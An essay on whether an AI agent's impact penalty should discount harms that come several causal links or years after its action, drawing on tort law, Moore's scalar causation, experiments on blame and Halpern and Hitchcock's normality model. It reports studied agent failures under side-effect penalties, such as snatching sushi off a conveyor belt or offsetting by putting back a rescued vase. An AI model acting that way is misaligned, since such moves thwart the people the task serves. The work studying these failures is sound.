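# Discounting responsibility for distant effects: causal distance, chain length and elapsed time in judging an AI agent's impact

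## Causal chains, impact penalties and three measures of distance

Discounting responsibility for distant effects means holding an actor less answerable for a result the further it is from the act. People do it when they blame the last person in a string of events more than the first, and courts do it when they refuse damages for harms too remote from the wrong. AI safety has a technical version of this practice. Some researchers propose to lower an AI agent's reward, the numerical score it learns to maximize, whenever it changes the world in ways its task does not require. Whoever sets such a penalty must decide whether an effect that comes several steps or several years after the agent's action should lower the reward as much as an immediate one.

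### Causal chains and the but-for test

A causal chain is a series of events in which each causes the next, and a link is the step from one event to the next. Suppose an AI agent that buys supplies for a factory orders a cheap solvent. The solvent enters a drain, it pollutes the river, the fish die, and a fishery downstream closes two years after the order. This chain has five events and four links. Suppose also that the closure is the only loss that matters, and that it equals 100 units on the scale of the agent's reward.

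The proximal cause is the one nearest to the outcome, here the death of the fish. A cause further back, such as the order, is distal. Attenuation is the weakening of attributed responsibility as the distance between cause and outcome grows. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, summarize earlier experiments in which people generally judged proximal events more causally responsible than distal ones.

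Before asking how much responsibility traces back to the order, we have to determine whether the order caused the closure. Under the but-for test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The U.S. Supreme Court described the procedure in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment discrimination case: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The Court added that events often have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, the collision may depend on both.

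Without the order there would have been no solvent in the drain and the fishery would still be open, so the order passes the test. Every later event in the chain passes equally, because the test gives only a yes or a no and takes no account of distance. Lawyers therefore add a second requirement, proximate cause, which need not be the proximal cause, the last event before the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several maxims for proximate cause rather than a precise definition, and courts treat these maxims as synonyms although they are not. Some concern remoteness or a freakish route from act to harm. Others concern foreseeability, or how well the actor could have predicted the outcome when acting.

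The but-for test also gives wrong answers in some well-known cases. Two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, join and burn it down. The house would have burned even if one of the fires had been absent, so under the test neither is a cause, a conclusion that courts uniformly reject. The opposite error occurs in coincidences. A railroad negligently delays a train, and much later, far down the track, a flood hits it. Without the delay the train would have escaped the flood, yet it seems wrong to say that the delay caused the damage.

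The problem with the two fires can also arise in the river case. If a second factory had released enough solvent in the same week to kill the fish by itself, removing the agent's order would have made no difference to the fishery, and the order would have failed the test. An impact penalty also compares the world with the agent's act to some world without it, so it is open to the same errors.

### The penalty and its baseline

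Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption that the agent did not need to cause to reach its objective. In her example, a robot carrying boxes bumps into a vase in its path and breaks it. The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could easily have gone around it. But if the designers reward only fast delivery, the robot has no reason to take the longer route.

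An impact penalty supplies one. It is an amount that the designers subtract from the agent's reward for changing the world relative to a baseline, the state of the world with which they compare the agent's effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each time step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task when the agent takes action a in state s, and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d is how far the actual state has moved from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that deviation weighs against the task. Suppose the short way across the room earns the robot 2 extra units of reward but breaks a vase, which counts as a deviation of 10, and β is 1. The short way then scores 8 less than the long way, so the robot walks around. *A Definition of Catastrophic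 Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) still describes research on side effects in these terms, with a baseline that is often a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

The formula allows necessary damage. Breaking eggs to make an omelette counts as a deviation, but the reward for the omelette can exceed the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette. The formula does, however, require someone to choose β. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), who call this factor λ, argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that no value works well in environments that react strongly to everything the agent does. Unless the factor is small, the agent does not act at all, but if it is small, the agent may cause the damage the penalty was meant to prevent.

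The deviation measure must also reflect the size of the impact. A simple option is to measure how hard it is to return to the baseline state, but this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases incurs no larger penalty than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, they compare how easily the agent could reach it from the current state and from the baseline, then average the reductions in reachability. A graded measure like this is needed to assign the fishery's closure an impact of 100 units rather than just record it as irreversible.

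As for the baseline, they compare three:

- Starting state: the world as it stood when the agent began.
- Inaction: the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Each baseline produces its own odd behavior. With the starting state as baseline, the agent is penalized even for changes it did not cause, so it tries to prevent them. In one simulated restaurant, the agent takes a dish of sushi off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. The inaction baseline avoids this problem but leads to another, called offsetting. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt, where it would have broken, afterwards puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the world without the agent. Stepwise inaction removes the motive for offsetting by penalizing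 each change only once, when the agent makes it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, a 2025 paper on agents that imagine the consequences of an action before they take it, adopts this baseline partly for that reason.

But stepwise inaction, in its plain form, misses effects that appear some time after the action that caused them. One step after the order, the river is clean whether or not the agent placed the order. By the time the fish die, the solvent is in the baseline too, because doing nothing at that point would not remove it from the water. The two worlds match at every comparison, so the 100 units never enter the agent's score. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts, which predict what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing from then on. Once the penalty can count distant effects, the designer has to decide how much weight to give them.

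There is little practical experience with such penalties. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), they are limited to relatively simple settings such as grid worlds, which are small simulated boards of squares, because the existing measures require an environment that the agent can observe in full. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could grant one another favors, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm among the risky ones from 43.9% to 24.1%. Part of the reduction came from agents helping less, as the share of favors granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers also tried an automatic check that used counterfactual comparison, a but-for test in software, to find which piece of code had broken another team's tests. Their results suggest that feedback about downstream effects can help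 agents keep granting favors by safer means.

### Links, elapsed time and lost probability

A fishery's closure is distant from a purchase order in three senses. Distance in links is the number of steps from the act to the effect, which is four in this case. Distance in elapsed time is how long the effect takes to appear, which is two years. Distance in lost probability is one minus the probability that the act leads to the effect. If each link has a 0.9 probability of holding, given that the earlier links held, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the lost probability is about 0.34.

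The three often grow together. An extra link usually takes some time, and it gives the chain one more place to break. They can also come apart completely:

| Case | Links | Elapsed time | Lost probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push topples a row of 200 dominoes | 200 | Seconds | Very little |
| A buried canister rusts through, leaks and poisons a well | 3 | Decades | Little, if the metal is sure to rust |
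| A match dropped on wet leaves starts a fire | 1 | Seconds | Nearly all |

Engelmann and Waldmann (2021), in *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, varied the length of a causal chain and the strength of its links separately. They found that longer chains and weaker links each made people's moral judgments more lenient.

### A discount at work

A distance discount is a factor below 1 that reduces the penalty for an effect according to its causal distance. Suppose the designers of the purchasing agent choose a factor of 0.8 for each link after the first. Solvent in the drain, one link from the order, would count at full weight. Pollution in the river would count at 0.8 and the death of the fish at 0.64. The closure of the fishery, four links away, would count at 0.8³, or 0.512, so a loss of 100 units would enter the agent's score as about 51.

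The discount can change what the agent does. If the cheap solvent saves 60 units over a safer one and β is 1, ordering it under the full penalty leaves the agent 40 units worse off, so the agent buys the safer product. With the discount, the same order leaves the agent 9 units ahead, even though the harm to the river and the fishery is the same.

The choice of measure matters as much as the factor. If the factor of 0.8 applied to each year instead of each link, the fishery's loss would count as 64 units. Suppose the last domino and the poisoned well each involve a loss of 100 units. Discounting by links reduces the domino loss to almost nothing, although it follows within seconds and almost surely, while the well's loss still counts as 64. Discounting by years leaves the domino loss whole and, if the canister takes thirty years to do its damage, reduces the well's loss to about a tenth of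 a unit.

Agents of this kind usually discount by time already. In standard reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards, the designer multiplies a value by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each further time step. This shrinks later benefits and harms alike. A distance discount applies only to the penalty, so the saving on the solvent stays at 60 while the penalty for harming the fishery shrinks.

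There are four views on whether to count the fishery's loss as 51 units rather than the full 100. Some would accept a reduction of this kind because they hold that responsibility itself fades along a causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar idea in the law, where causal contribution is said to be subject to a "petering out" with remoteness. Others hold that distance merely stands in for improbability, so the loss might count as 66 units if each link holds nine times in ten, and as the full 100 if the chain is certain. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) takes a position close to this, tracing attenuation to how abnormal the circumstances must be for the chain to run. A stricter view is that delayed and indirect effects count in full, so the agent should answer for all 100 units whether the fishery closes tomorrow or in two years. The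 fourth view is that tracing effects needs a cutoff, because even a small act may have large and practically unpredictable consequences, known as butterfly effects, and an agent held responsible for all of them could hardly act at all.

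## The view that responsibility fades along a causal chain

The most direct reason for counting the fishery's closure as 51 units instead of 100 is that the purchasing agent is less responsible for the closure than for the solvent in the drain. On this view, causal distance itself reduces responsibility, even if every step in the chain was certain to follow and the agent knew when it placed the order that the fishery would close. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a version of this view in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009).

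### Moore's argument from the law

Moore thinks that when judges make liability depend on causation, they should follow a relation between events that holds whatever anybody thinks of it. Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, explains that on this view, if nothing in the world corresponds to a legal distinction such as the one between proximate causes and other causes, judges must either change the distinction or base it on something other than causation.

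Judges never trace responsibility indefinitely, and Moore thinks they are right to stop, even though he finds no sharp line in nature between proximate and other causes. He explains this by arguing that causation is scalar, meaning that one event can be more or less of a cause of another. If two attackers wound a man who then bleeds to death, the one whose blow drew more blood was more of a cause of the death. Moore also argues that causation weakens along a chain in proportion to the number of events that transmit it. Eventually so little is left that judges can ignore it, though there is no exact point where this happens.

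In one of Moore's examples, a business partner reveals your trade secrets and you lose a customer. Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a necessary condition for that loss, since history would have gone differently without it, yet it seems absurd to list Caesar among the causes. Moore rules him out because of the number of events in between, and not merely because two thousand years have passed.

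In another of Moore's cases, a streetcar driver speeds recklessly early in his route, so the car reaches a certain spot just as a tree falls there, and a passenger is injured. The speeding seems too remote for legal responsibility, and Moore again cites the number of intervening events. A simpler explanation is that speeding earlier in the route did not make an encounter with a falling tree more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a settled feature of the law that an act brings no liability for a harm if it did not raise the probability of that harm.

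Moore also applies scalar causation to accomplices. Suppose one man lures a victim into a deserted alley and another shoots her. Under the usual doctrine, the gunman's free choice breaks the causal chain, so the accomplice did not cause the death and lawyers need some other ground for punishing him. Moore denies that chains break in this way. He holds that the accomplice also caused the death, though usually to a lesser degree, partly because more events lie between his act and the death.

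Catholic moral theology has an older gradation of the same sort. Theologians use the term "material cooperation" for helping with a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's intention, and they distinguish proximate from remote help. The closer the help is to the wrong, the stronger the reason the helper needs. A hardware shop can sell ladders for ordinary profit even though a buyer may use one in a burglary, but a servant who holds the ladder at the window would need a much stronger reason.

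This rule is about what would justify an act beforehand, so it matches an impact penalty more closely than a rule about shares of blame does. At full weight, the agent gains by ordering the cheap solvent only if doing so saves more than 100 units, but with the discount, a saving of 52 is enough.

Moore also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law, which contrasts fading with other explanations of why judges stop tracing a causal chain. Some stopping rules are openly matters of policy. For a time, a railroad whose sparks burned down a whole town was liable only for the house or houses that the sparks ignited directly. Judges justified the rule as protection for a young industry and did not claim that it reflected what the sparks had caused.

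A different test makes liability depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Moore objects that this is redundant, because a court has already considered what the defendant foresaw, or should have foreseen, in deciding whether he was at fault. The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that voluntary human acts and coincidences cut off responsibility. Moore thinks this accounts for the sudden breaks in legal causation but not its gradual fading.

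The argument works only if responsibility fades gradually in a way judges can follow, and critics have long doubted that it does. In one American case the killer mailed poisoned candy from California to a victim on the other side of the country, and the distance seems irrelevant to her guilt. A bomb that lay buried for years injures its victim as surely as a new one. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo answered that the community feels strongly that distance in space and time does matter. Moore looks for a better basis than community feeling, and suggests that miles and years are a rough proxy for the number of events, which is what weakens causation. In the fishery case, then, the four links would matter, and the two years would matter only as a sign of them.

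### Equal necessity and the counting of events

An obvious reply is that every link in a simple chain is equally necessary, since the order and the death of the fish both pass the but-for test. Philosophers disagree about whether causation is transitive, meaning that A causes C whenever A causes B and B causes C. But Halpern and Hitchcock observe in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that even those who deny transitivity in general have not questioned it for simple chains, where the last event would not have happened without the first.

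This reply shows that the order is a cause of the closure, but not that it is as much of a cause as the death of the fish, because but-for necessity is all-or-nothing and Moore's claim is about degree. A fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, yet people call the match the cause. John Stuart Mill, however, held that philosophers have no right to single out one condition in this way. Something can also be a cause without being necessary, as the case of the two fires shows. Moore himself denies that causation consists in but-for dependence, so he must explain what weakens along the chain if the dependence does not.

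Beebee finds little in the book to fill this gap beyond appeals to intuition, which she thinks is inconsistent here. People readily discuss the present effects of the Industrial Revolution or of the British colonization of Australia, and she has never heard anyone object that too many events have happened since.

Beebee also distinguishes an ordering from a measure. Within one chain, Moore can say that the accomplice is less of a cause than the gunman, because the accomplice's act comes earlier. But judges have to treat different cases consistently. If the speeding is too remote from the injury on the streetcar, they need to know whether a shipyard worker's exposure to asbestos is also too remote from the cancer he develops years later. That takes a measure common to both chains, and she doubts one is possible, because events have parts. A wedding includes the bride's entrance, the hymns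 and the vows, and each hymn has verses. Unless there is a principled place to stop dividing, any stretch of time contains infinitely many events.

A discount on links would have the same problem. If an engineer described the river chain in twice the detail, adding steps such as the delivery and the cracked drum, it would have eight links instead of four. At the same factor of 0.8, the penalty would fall from 51 units to 21 with no change in the river.

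Beebee also does not think that any measure could fit existing law. In the late 1980s the US government paid reparations to people of Japanese descent whom it had interned during the Second World War. A New Zealand tribunal can hear Māori claims about government acts as far back as 1840. If responsibility can last for 170 years, it is hard to see how it could run out within an hour on a streetcar. A defender of Moore might answer that a government that keeps land it wrongly took commits a continuing wrong, so there is no long chain to trace. That would explain the land claims better than it explains payments for an internment that ended in the 1940s.

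Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, go further and argue that degrees of causation are unnecessary. Philosophers who believe in such degrees explain them by something else, such as probability or closeness in time. Baron and colleagues propose using that other factor directly to determine how responsible each person is. They discuss a case in which three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid at a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the water, all of the second's evaporates, and a single drop of the third's gets in. They argue that instead of saying the first person was more of a cause of the pollution than the third, we can just as well say that he caused more pollution.

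An impact penalty already measures how much harm the agent caused. The order led to the whole loss of 100 units, so a designer who wants to count only 51 needs a reason why the length of the chain should also matter. Baron and colleagues allow that responsibility could be apportioned directly by distance in time, which would provide such a reason. But the discount would then rest on a moral claim about distance rather than a theory of causation.

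The point where legal tracing stops can also be explained without assuming that responsibility fades. According to Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, one cause is closer to an effect than a second cause when the second influences the effect through the first. Lawyers trace back from the injury along this path until they reach something that absorbs the responsibility, however near or far that is. In the river case, no other person stands between the order and the closure, so on this account nothing along the way seems to absorb the agent's responsibility.

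### What the experiments varied

Cardozo's appeal to community feeling is a psychological claim, and experiments give it mixed support. The results depend largely on whether the researchers changed the number of links in the chain, the order of the causes or the relation between the people involved.

Brickman, Ryan and Wortman (1975) told participants about an immediate and a prior cause of a car accident. They varied the length of the causal chain and whether the causes lay in a person or in the circumstances. According to Chu and Shaw's summary in *Causal Chaining* (2005), participants gave more weight to causes in the person, wherever those causes stood in the chain. Longer chains did make the accident seem less foreseeable.

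Chu and Shaw's own experiment also suggests that people want an explanation to reach a person. They showed 154 students an outcome, such as losing a job, together with its immediate cause, and let them ask for earlier causes one at a time until the outcome seemed fully explained. The students used an average of about two of the five possible causes, and stopped more often at a personal trait than at a circumstance. Because the experiment measured how soon people stop looking for explanations, it does not show that they hold the earlier causes less responsible.

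Vinokur and Ajzen (1982), in *Relative importance of prior and immediate events*, varied the order of causes in two experiments and found that people gave earlier events more importance, the reverse of fading. In the first, 170 students judged members of a team who had either begun or finished solving a problem. In the second, 206 students rated prior and immediate causes of four life events. There, the effect depended on an event's place in the causal chain rather than its place in time, and it appeared only when the events were about equally relevant to the outcome.

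Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposes that people credit each event with how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. This could reconcile such findings with others that favor the last event. Suppose two strangers toss coins and win a prize if the coins match. The first toss leaves the chance of winning at one half and the second decides the outcome, so the second gets the credit. In a causal chain, the first event often changes the probability most. If each link in the river case holds nine times in ten, and the closure could not have happened otherwise, the order raises its probability from 0 to about 0.66. The solvent in the drain raises it to 0.73, the pollution to 0.81 and the death of the fish to 0.9. By this rule the order, the earliest event, deserves the most credit. Spellman found the predicted pattern in four experiments with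 college students, for both causal and noncausal sequences.

People do seem to attribute more responsibility to the later of two agents who act independently. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Lagnado and Channon (2008) among the evidence for this. Lagnado and Channon also varied whether each agent acted intentionally, and participants rated intentional agents as more of a cause.

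Cheung and colleagues studied chains in which one person brings about another's act. In their first study, 90 British participants read that Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. When the researchers converted the ratings to shares of 100, Ben received 58 for causing the death and Adam 42. The shares of blame were closer, at 54 and 46. British and American criminal law do not rank the attacker above the instigator, and often treat the person who hires a killer as the more culpable.

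The second study tested distance more directly by adding a link to the causal chain. In the longer version of this story, Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg and later dies when the injury makes her fall. Across three such stories and 256 participants, the extra link lowered ratings of causation and deserved punishment for both men but had no significant effect on blame. The effect on ratings of causation was small, at 0.02 on a 0-to-1 measure of effect size, compared with 0.31 for the difference between attacker and instigator. In the fourth study, with 384 participants and explicit information about what each man intended, the extra link had no significant effect on causation, blame or punishment.

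This is weak support for discounting responsibility for each link in the chain, although one result favors Moore over the equal-necessity reply. Participants in the fourth study thought the death was less likely without the instigator than without the attacker, but they still rated the attacker as more of a cause, so they were apparently considering more than necessity. Cheung and colleagues suggest that the attacker's physical contact with the victim may explain the difference, but an AI agent's purchase order involves no physical contact with a fishery.

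Extra links can even increase blame. Frenga, Schweitzera and McCrea (2024), in *Reversal of Fortune*, report that in early experiments on negligence, people blamed defendants more when fewer steps separated the careless act from the harm. But they reasoned that each further step may give the defendant another chance to prevent the harm, and they ran three studies, with 338 participants in total, on when added distance increases blame. If the purchasing agent could have recalled the solvent at any time before it reached the river, a longer chain would mean it had missed more chances to do so.

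Elapsed time is hard to separate from the number of links. When Cheung and colleagues added the fall, they also lengthened the interval between the attack and the death, and they leave separating closeness in time from physical closeness to future work. Vinokur and Ajzen found that causal order mattered and order in time did not. This is evidence against discounting responsibility as time passes, but it does not show how people judge a delay of two years.

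Long delays may not weaken judgments of causation when people expect them. *Causing Time* gives the example of smoking, which people understand to raise the probability of cancer over a lifetime. Beliefs about causation also affect judgments of time. In the three experiments of *Perceived Causality as a Cue to Temporal Distance*, participants judged causally related events to be closer together in time than unrelated events separated by the same interval. Someone convinced that the order closed the fishery might therefore perceive the two years as shorter than someone who doubts it. A designer who wanted to discount responsibility for elapsed time would do better to rely on dates than on how distant an effect feels.

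### "Broke," "caused" and "fault"

Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from the wording of the questions. Rose, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Cause and fault in development*, told children aged three to nine about Andy, who hits Suzy with his bike. She falls into a fence, and the fence breaks. The researchers then asked who broke the fence, who caused it to break and whose fault it was. In a second experiment, one child lets go of another's safety rope, and the climber falls and breaks something. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the distal cause, the person who acted first.

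| Wording of the question | Hitting or startling someone (413 children) | Letting go of a rope (384 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Who "broke" or "cracked" it? | 11.6% | 8.3% |
| Who "caused" it to break or crack? | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| Whose "fault" is it? | 70.8% | 65.6% |

Three-year-olds tended to name the person nearest the damage, whichever question they were asked. Children began to give different answers to different questions at about four in the first experiment and at five or six in the second. With age, they increasingly said the person who acted first was at fault. Rose and colleagues note that adults also use "broke" for direct causes and "caused" for indirect ones.

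A researcher who had asked only who broke the fence would have found steep attenuation. Asking about fault gives the opposite result, and fault is much closer to what Moore means by responsibility. The result probably differs from the story of Adam and Ben because Suzy had no choice about falling, whereas Ben could have refused to attack. The solvent order led to the closed fishery through a drain, a river and some fish, with no person in between who could have refused, so the purchasing agent's position is more like Andy's than Adam's.

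Rating scales may also mislead. Participants in experiments on causation often give middling ratings, and some philosophers take this as evidence that people think causation comes in degrees. Baron and colleagues suggest that participants may instead be reporting how sure they are that something was a cause. They cite 2022 work by O'Neill and others, in which people gave middling ratings with low confidence and extreme ratings with high confidence.

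### Discounting a certain and foreseen effect

To apply this view to an AI agent, a designer must assume that the penalty should match the agent's share of responsibility. Moore makes the corresponding assumption about courts because he thinks criminal law serves deserved punishment and tort law serves the duty to repair wrongs, and both depend on what a person caused. His encyclopedia entry also describes legal economists who think liability exists to give people incentives, and on their theory it need not follow causation. An impact penalty is an incentive meant to make the agent buy the safer solvent, so even a designer who agrees that responsibility fades would need a further argument before lowering the penalty for distant effects.

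A designer who accepts that further step would discount the fishery's closure even if the agent had foreseen it with certainty. The closure would count as 51 units whether each link held nine times in ten or every time, because the 49-unit reduction doesn't reflect uncertainty. If the chain were also uncertain, the designer could reduce the penalty again to account for that.

The discount could apply to links or to time, and Moore's readers disagree about which he means. Baron and colleagues describe his measure as closeness in time, but in the passages that Beebee quotes, Moore counts events. He also says that strength diminishes "in proportion" to the number of events, which suggests a linear decline rather than a constant factor. If each link after the first removed a fifth of the original weight, the closure would count as 40 units instead of 51, and an effect six or more links away would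 count for nothing, however certain it was.

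## The view that distance stands in for improbability

A long causal chain is usually less likely to run to its end than a short one, because more things have to happen along the way. The fishery closes only if the solvent gets from the drain to the river, it is strong enough there to kill the fish, and the fishery has no other stock to rely on. Some people hold that this lower probability is the only reason to judge the fishery's closure more leniently than the solvent in the drain. On this view, unlike Moore's, a closure that was certain and foreseen would count in full, regardless of how many links the chain had or how long it took.

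### The burning ship

*Graded Causation and Defaults* formalizes this idea with a story about a ship. A lit match sets fire to a cask of rum, the fire destroys the ship, Lloyd's of London loses a large sum on the insurance, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. Moore uses cases like this to argue that causation itself weakens along a chain. Halpern and Hitchcock derive the same weakening in a different way.

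Their model has nine variables, each equal to 1 if something is the case and 0 if it is not. Five describe the circumstances: a lit match (M), rum near the match (R), further flammable material (F), a Lloyd's policy on the ship (LI) and the executive's mental instability (EU). The other four describe results, each with its own equation:

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RI = min(M, R) | The rum ignites if there is a lit match and rum near it. |
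| SD = min(RI, F) | The fire destroys the ship if the rum ignites and there is more material to burn. |
| LL = min(SD, LI) | Lloyd's suffers a loss if the fire destroys the ship and Lloyd's insures it. |
| ES = min(LL, EU) | The executive kills himself if Lloyd's suffers a loss and he is unstable. |

The function "min" returns the smaller of two values, so a result occurs only if both of its conditions hold. In the story all nine variables equal 1. The chain from the match to the suicide has four links, the same number as the chain from the purchase order to the closed fishery.

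By the equations alone, the match and the insurer's loss are equally causes of the suicide, because the executive would have lived if either had not happened. To grade the two causes, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible worlds, each a list of values for the variables, by how normal they are. One world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, usually neither ranks above the other.

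A witness for a cause is a world where the cause is absent and the outcome does not happen. Other circumstances in that world may also differ from the real ones, provided that the cause would still have produced the outcome under them. This allows either of two fires that burn down a house to count as a cause, because without the other fire, the house would burn only if this one reached it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual world, and they grade each cause by its most normal witness.

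They assume that all five circumstances are unusual. In the witness for the match, nobody lights it, but the rum, the other fuel, the policy and the executive's instability must all remain. If any of them were missing, lighting the match would not have led to the suicide, so the world would not show that the match made a difference. The witness for the insurer's loss can be much more normal. The executive kills himself if Lloyd's loses the money, however the loss came about, so this world needs no match, rum, other fuel or policy, and his instability is the only unusual thing left in it. Because its witness is more normal, the loss ranks as the stronger cause. The match still counts as a cause because its witness is more normal than the actual world, which also contains a lit match.

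Halpern and Hitchcock compare only the two ends of the chain, but their equations also give results for the events in between. The match needs four unusual circumstances to lead to the final outcome, the burning rum three, the loss of the ship two and the insurer's loss one. Causal strength fades at every step, as Moore thinks it should, but it fades because the unusual circumstances add up. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that attenuation is "not just a function of spatiotemporal distance or the number of links." It depends on how abnormal the circumstances must be for the chain to run from start to finish.

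The example alone cannot establish this, because each link adds exactly one unusual circumstance, so distance and abnormality increase together. To separate them, suppose the ship regularly carries rum and other flammable goods, and Lloyd's insures most ships of its kind. Then the only unusual thing in the best witness for either cause is the executive's instability. The match is now as strong a cause as the insurer's loss, although it is still four links from the suicide.

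The result therefore depends on what counts as typical, which Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open. They expect people to argue about it, as a lawyer would have to defend her assumptions about what was normal. In the river case, if the drain always empties into the river and the fishery has always relied on these fish, nothing unusual has to happen after the order, so the order's causal strength does not fade.

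### What happened in the Faulkner case

Halpern and Hitchcock present their story as *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877, in which the executive's widow sued for compensation and lost. The real case seems to have been quite different. The University of Minnesota Law Library's page on *Regina v. Cunningham*, a later case that cites *Faulkner*, describes a criminal prosecution. Robert Faulkner was a crewman on the *Zemindar*, sailing from Demerara to Liverpool with £50,000 of rum, sugar and cotton. He bored a hole in a cask to steal some rum, could not stop the flow, and lit a match to see what he was doing. The rum caught fire and the ship was lost.

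The jury convicted Faulkner of maliciously setting fire to the ship after the trial judge told them that his intent to steal was enough, but the appeal court quashed the conviction. No insurer's loss, suicide or widow's claim appears in this account or in the extracts from the judgments in Justia's *Regina v. Faulkner*, so it is safest to treat the end of the story as a thought experiment. The model works equally well for an invented case, but it then lacks the support of a court ruling that the match was too remote a cause of the death.

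The real judgments give the improbability view more limited support. The prosecution argued that a man committing a felony is criminally responsible for everything that results. Justice Fitzgerald rejected this where the result "was not a probable consequence of his act" and he could not reasonably have foreseen or intended it. The ship's burning was only two links from the match, so the length of the chain can hardly have mattered. But the court was deciding whether Faulkner had acted maliciously, and the judges did not deny that his match had caused the fire.

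The English court in *Cunningham* (1957) took a similar approach. Cunningham tore a gas meter off a pipe to steal the coins inside, and gas seeped through a wall and partially asphyxiated the woman next door. The court held that he had acted maliciously only if he intended the harm or recklessly disregarded the risk of it.

### Sensitive and stable causes

The philosopher David Lewis made the same point about luck with the example of a letter of recommendation. He writes a strong letter for one candidate, who gets the job. The runner-up takes a post at her second-choice university, displacing another candidate. That candidate goes elsewhere and meets his future spouse there, and they have a child who later dies. Lewis accepts that his letter was a cause of the child's death, since without it the child would never have been born. But he calls this "sensitive causation" because the link between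 the letter and the death depended on an elaborate set of background circumstances.

The philosopher James Woodward (2006) calls such causes unstable. If the circumstances had been slightly different, the letter would not have led to the death, or the death would not have depended on the letter. Woodward argues that people often take stability into account when they judge causes. A row of 200 dominoes is long but fairly stable, whereas a match that starts a fire in wet leaves is one link from its effect and very unstable.

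A causal chain can be sensitive without being improbable. Suppose the purchasing agent has checked that the drain is open, the river is low and the fishery has no other stock. The chain is as sensitive as before, since a change in any of these conditions would break it, but the agent knows that they all hold. On the improbability view, the agent should get no reduction in responsibility, because it has good reason to think the chain will run.

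Normality is also broader than probability, as a study by Knobe and Fraser (2008) illustrates. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, although both groups usually do. One day a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the statement that the assistant did −1.2. The two acts were about equally common, so the difference seems to come from the rule. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately allow normality to include rules as well as frequencies. A designer who wants to reduce a penalty only for improbability would have to leave rules out of the measure of normality.

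Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, try to measure the role of luck. They compare two people who each drop a lit match and start a fire at a gas station. One is standing next to a pump. The other is two hundred feet away, and the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station. A theory based only on whether the match was a cause treats both people alike, although the second seems less responsible. The framework scores a cause by averaging over different choices of which circumstances to hold fixed, and the analyst can give freak circumstances little weight.

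In Urbaniak and colleagues' main example of an unreliable path, one enemy poisons a desert traveler's water with cyanide and another shoots a hole in his canteen. The traveler drinks the water before the canteen empties, and the poison kills him. The poisoner scores 1/3 if the poison is always fatal, but only 5/24, or about 0.21, if the dose is fatal one time in ten. They think the score should fall because the killing then depended on luck.

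However, the score in their calculation falls because the weights change, not because of luck. To represent the weak dose, they add a variable for whether the cyanide was fatal, so the average runs over eight sets of circumstances instead of four. The one set that gives the poisoner a full score of 1 now has a twelfth of the weight instead of a sixth. Urbaniak and colleagues give this explanation themselves, and they note that the poisoning is just as sufficient for the death as before. The calculation also takes it as known that the dose was fatal, so a dose that kills 99 times in 100 would give the same 5/24. The example supports the intuition that unreliable paths reduce responsibility, but the score depends on how finely the analyst describes the path. Beebee raised a similar problem for Moore's counting of events.

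The framework doesn't independently support using distance either. When one variable affects an outcome only through another, Urbaniak and colleagues want the nearer cause to score higher, but they call this a convention and say that a method favoring the more distant cause would be equally principled.

### When a link is someone else's choice

In law, the kind of link can matter more than the number of links. Under Hart and Honoré's doctrine, a later person's deliberate act cuts off an earlier person's responsibility, but a careless act does not. Suppose Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob then throws a cigarette into it. If Bob is careless, Anne's negligence is a cause of the fire. If he acts maliciously, the law no longer treats her negligence as a cause, even though the chain from the spill to the fire is just as long.

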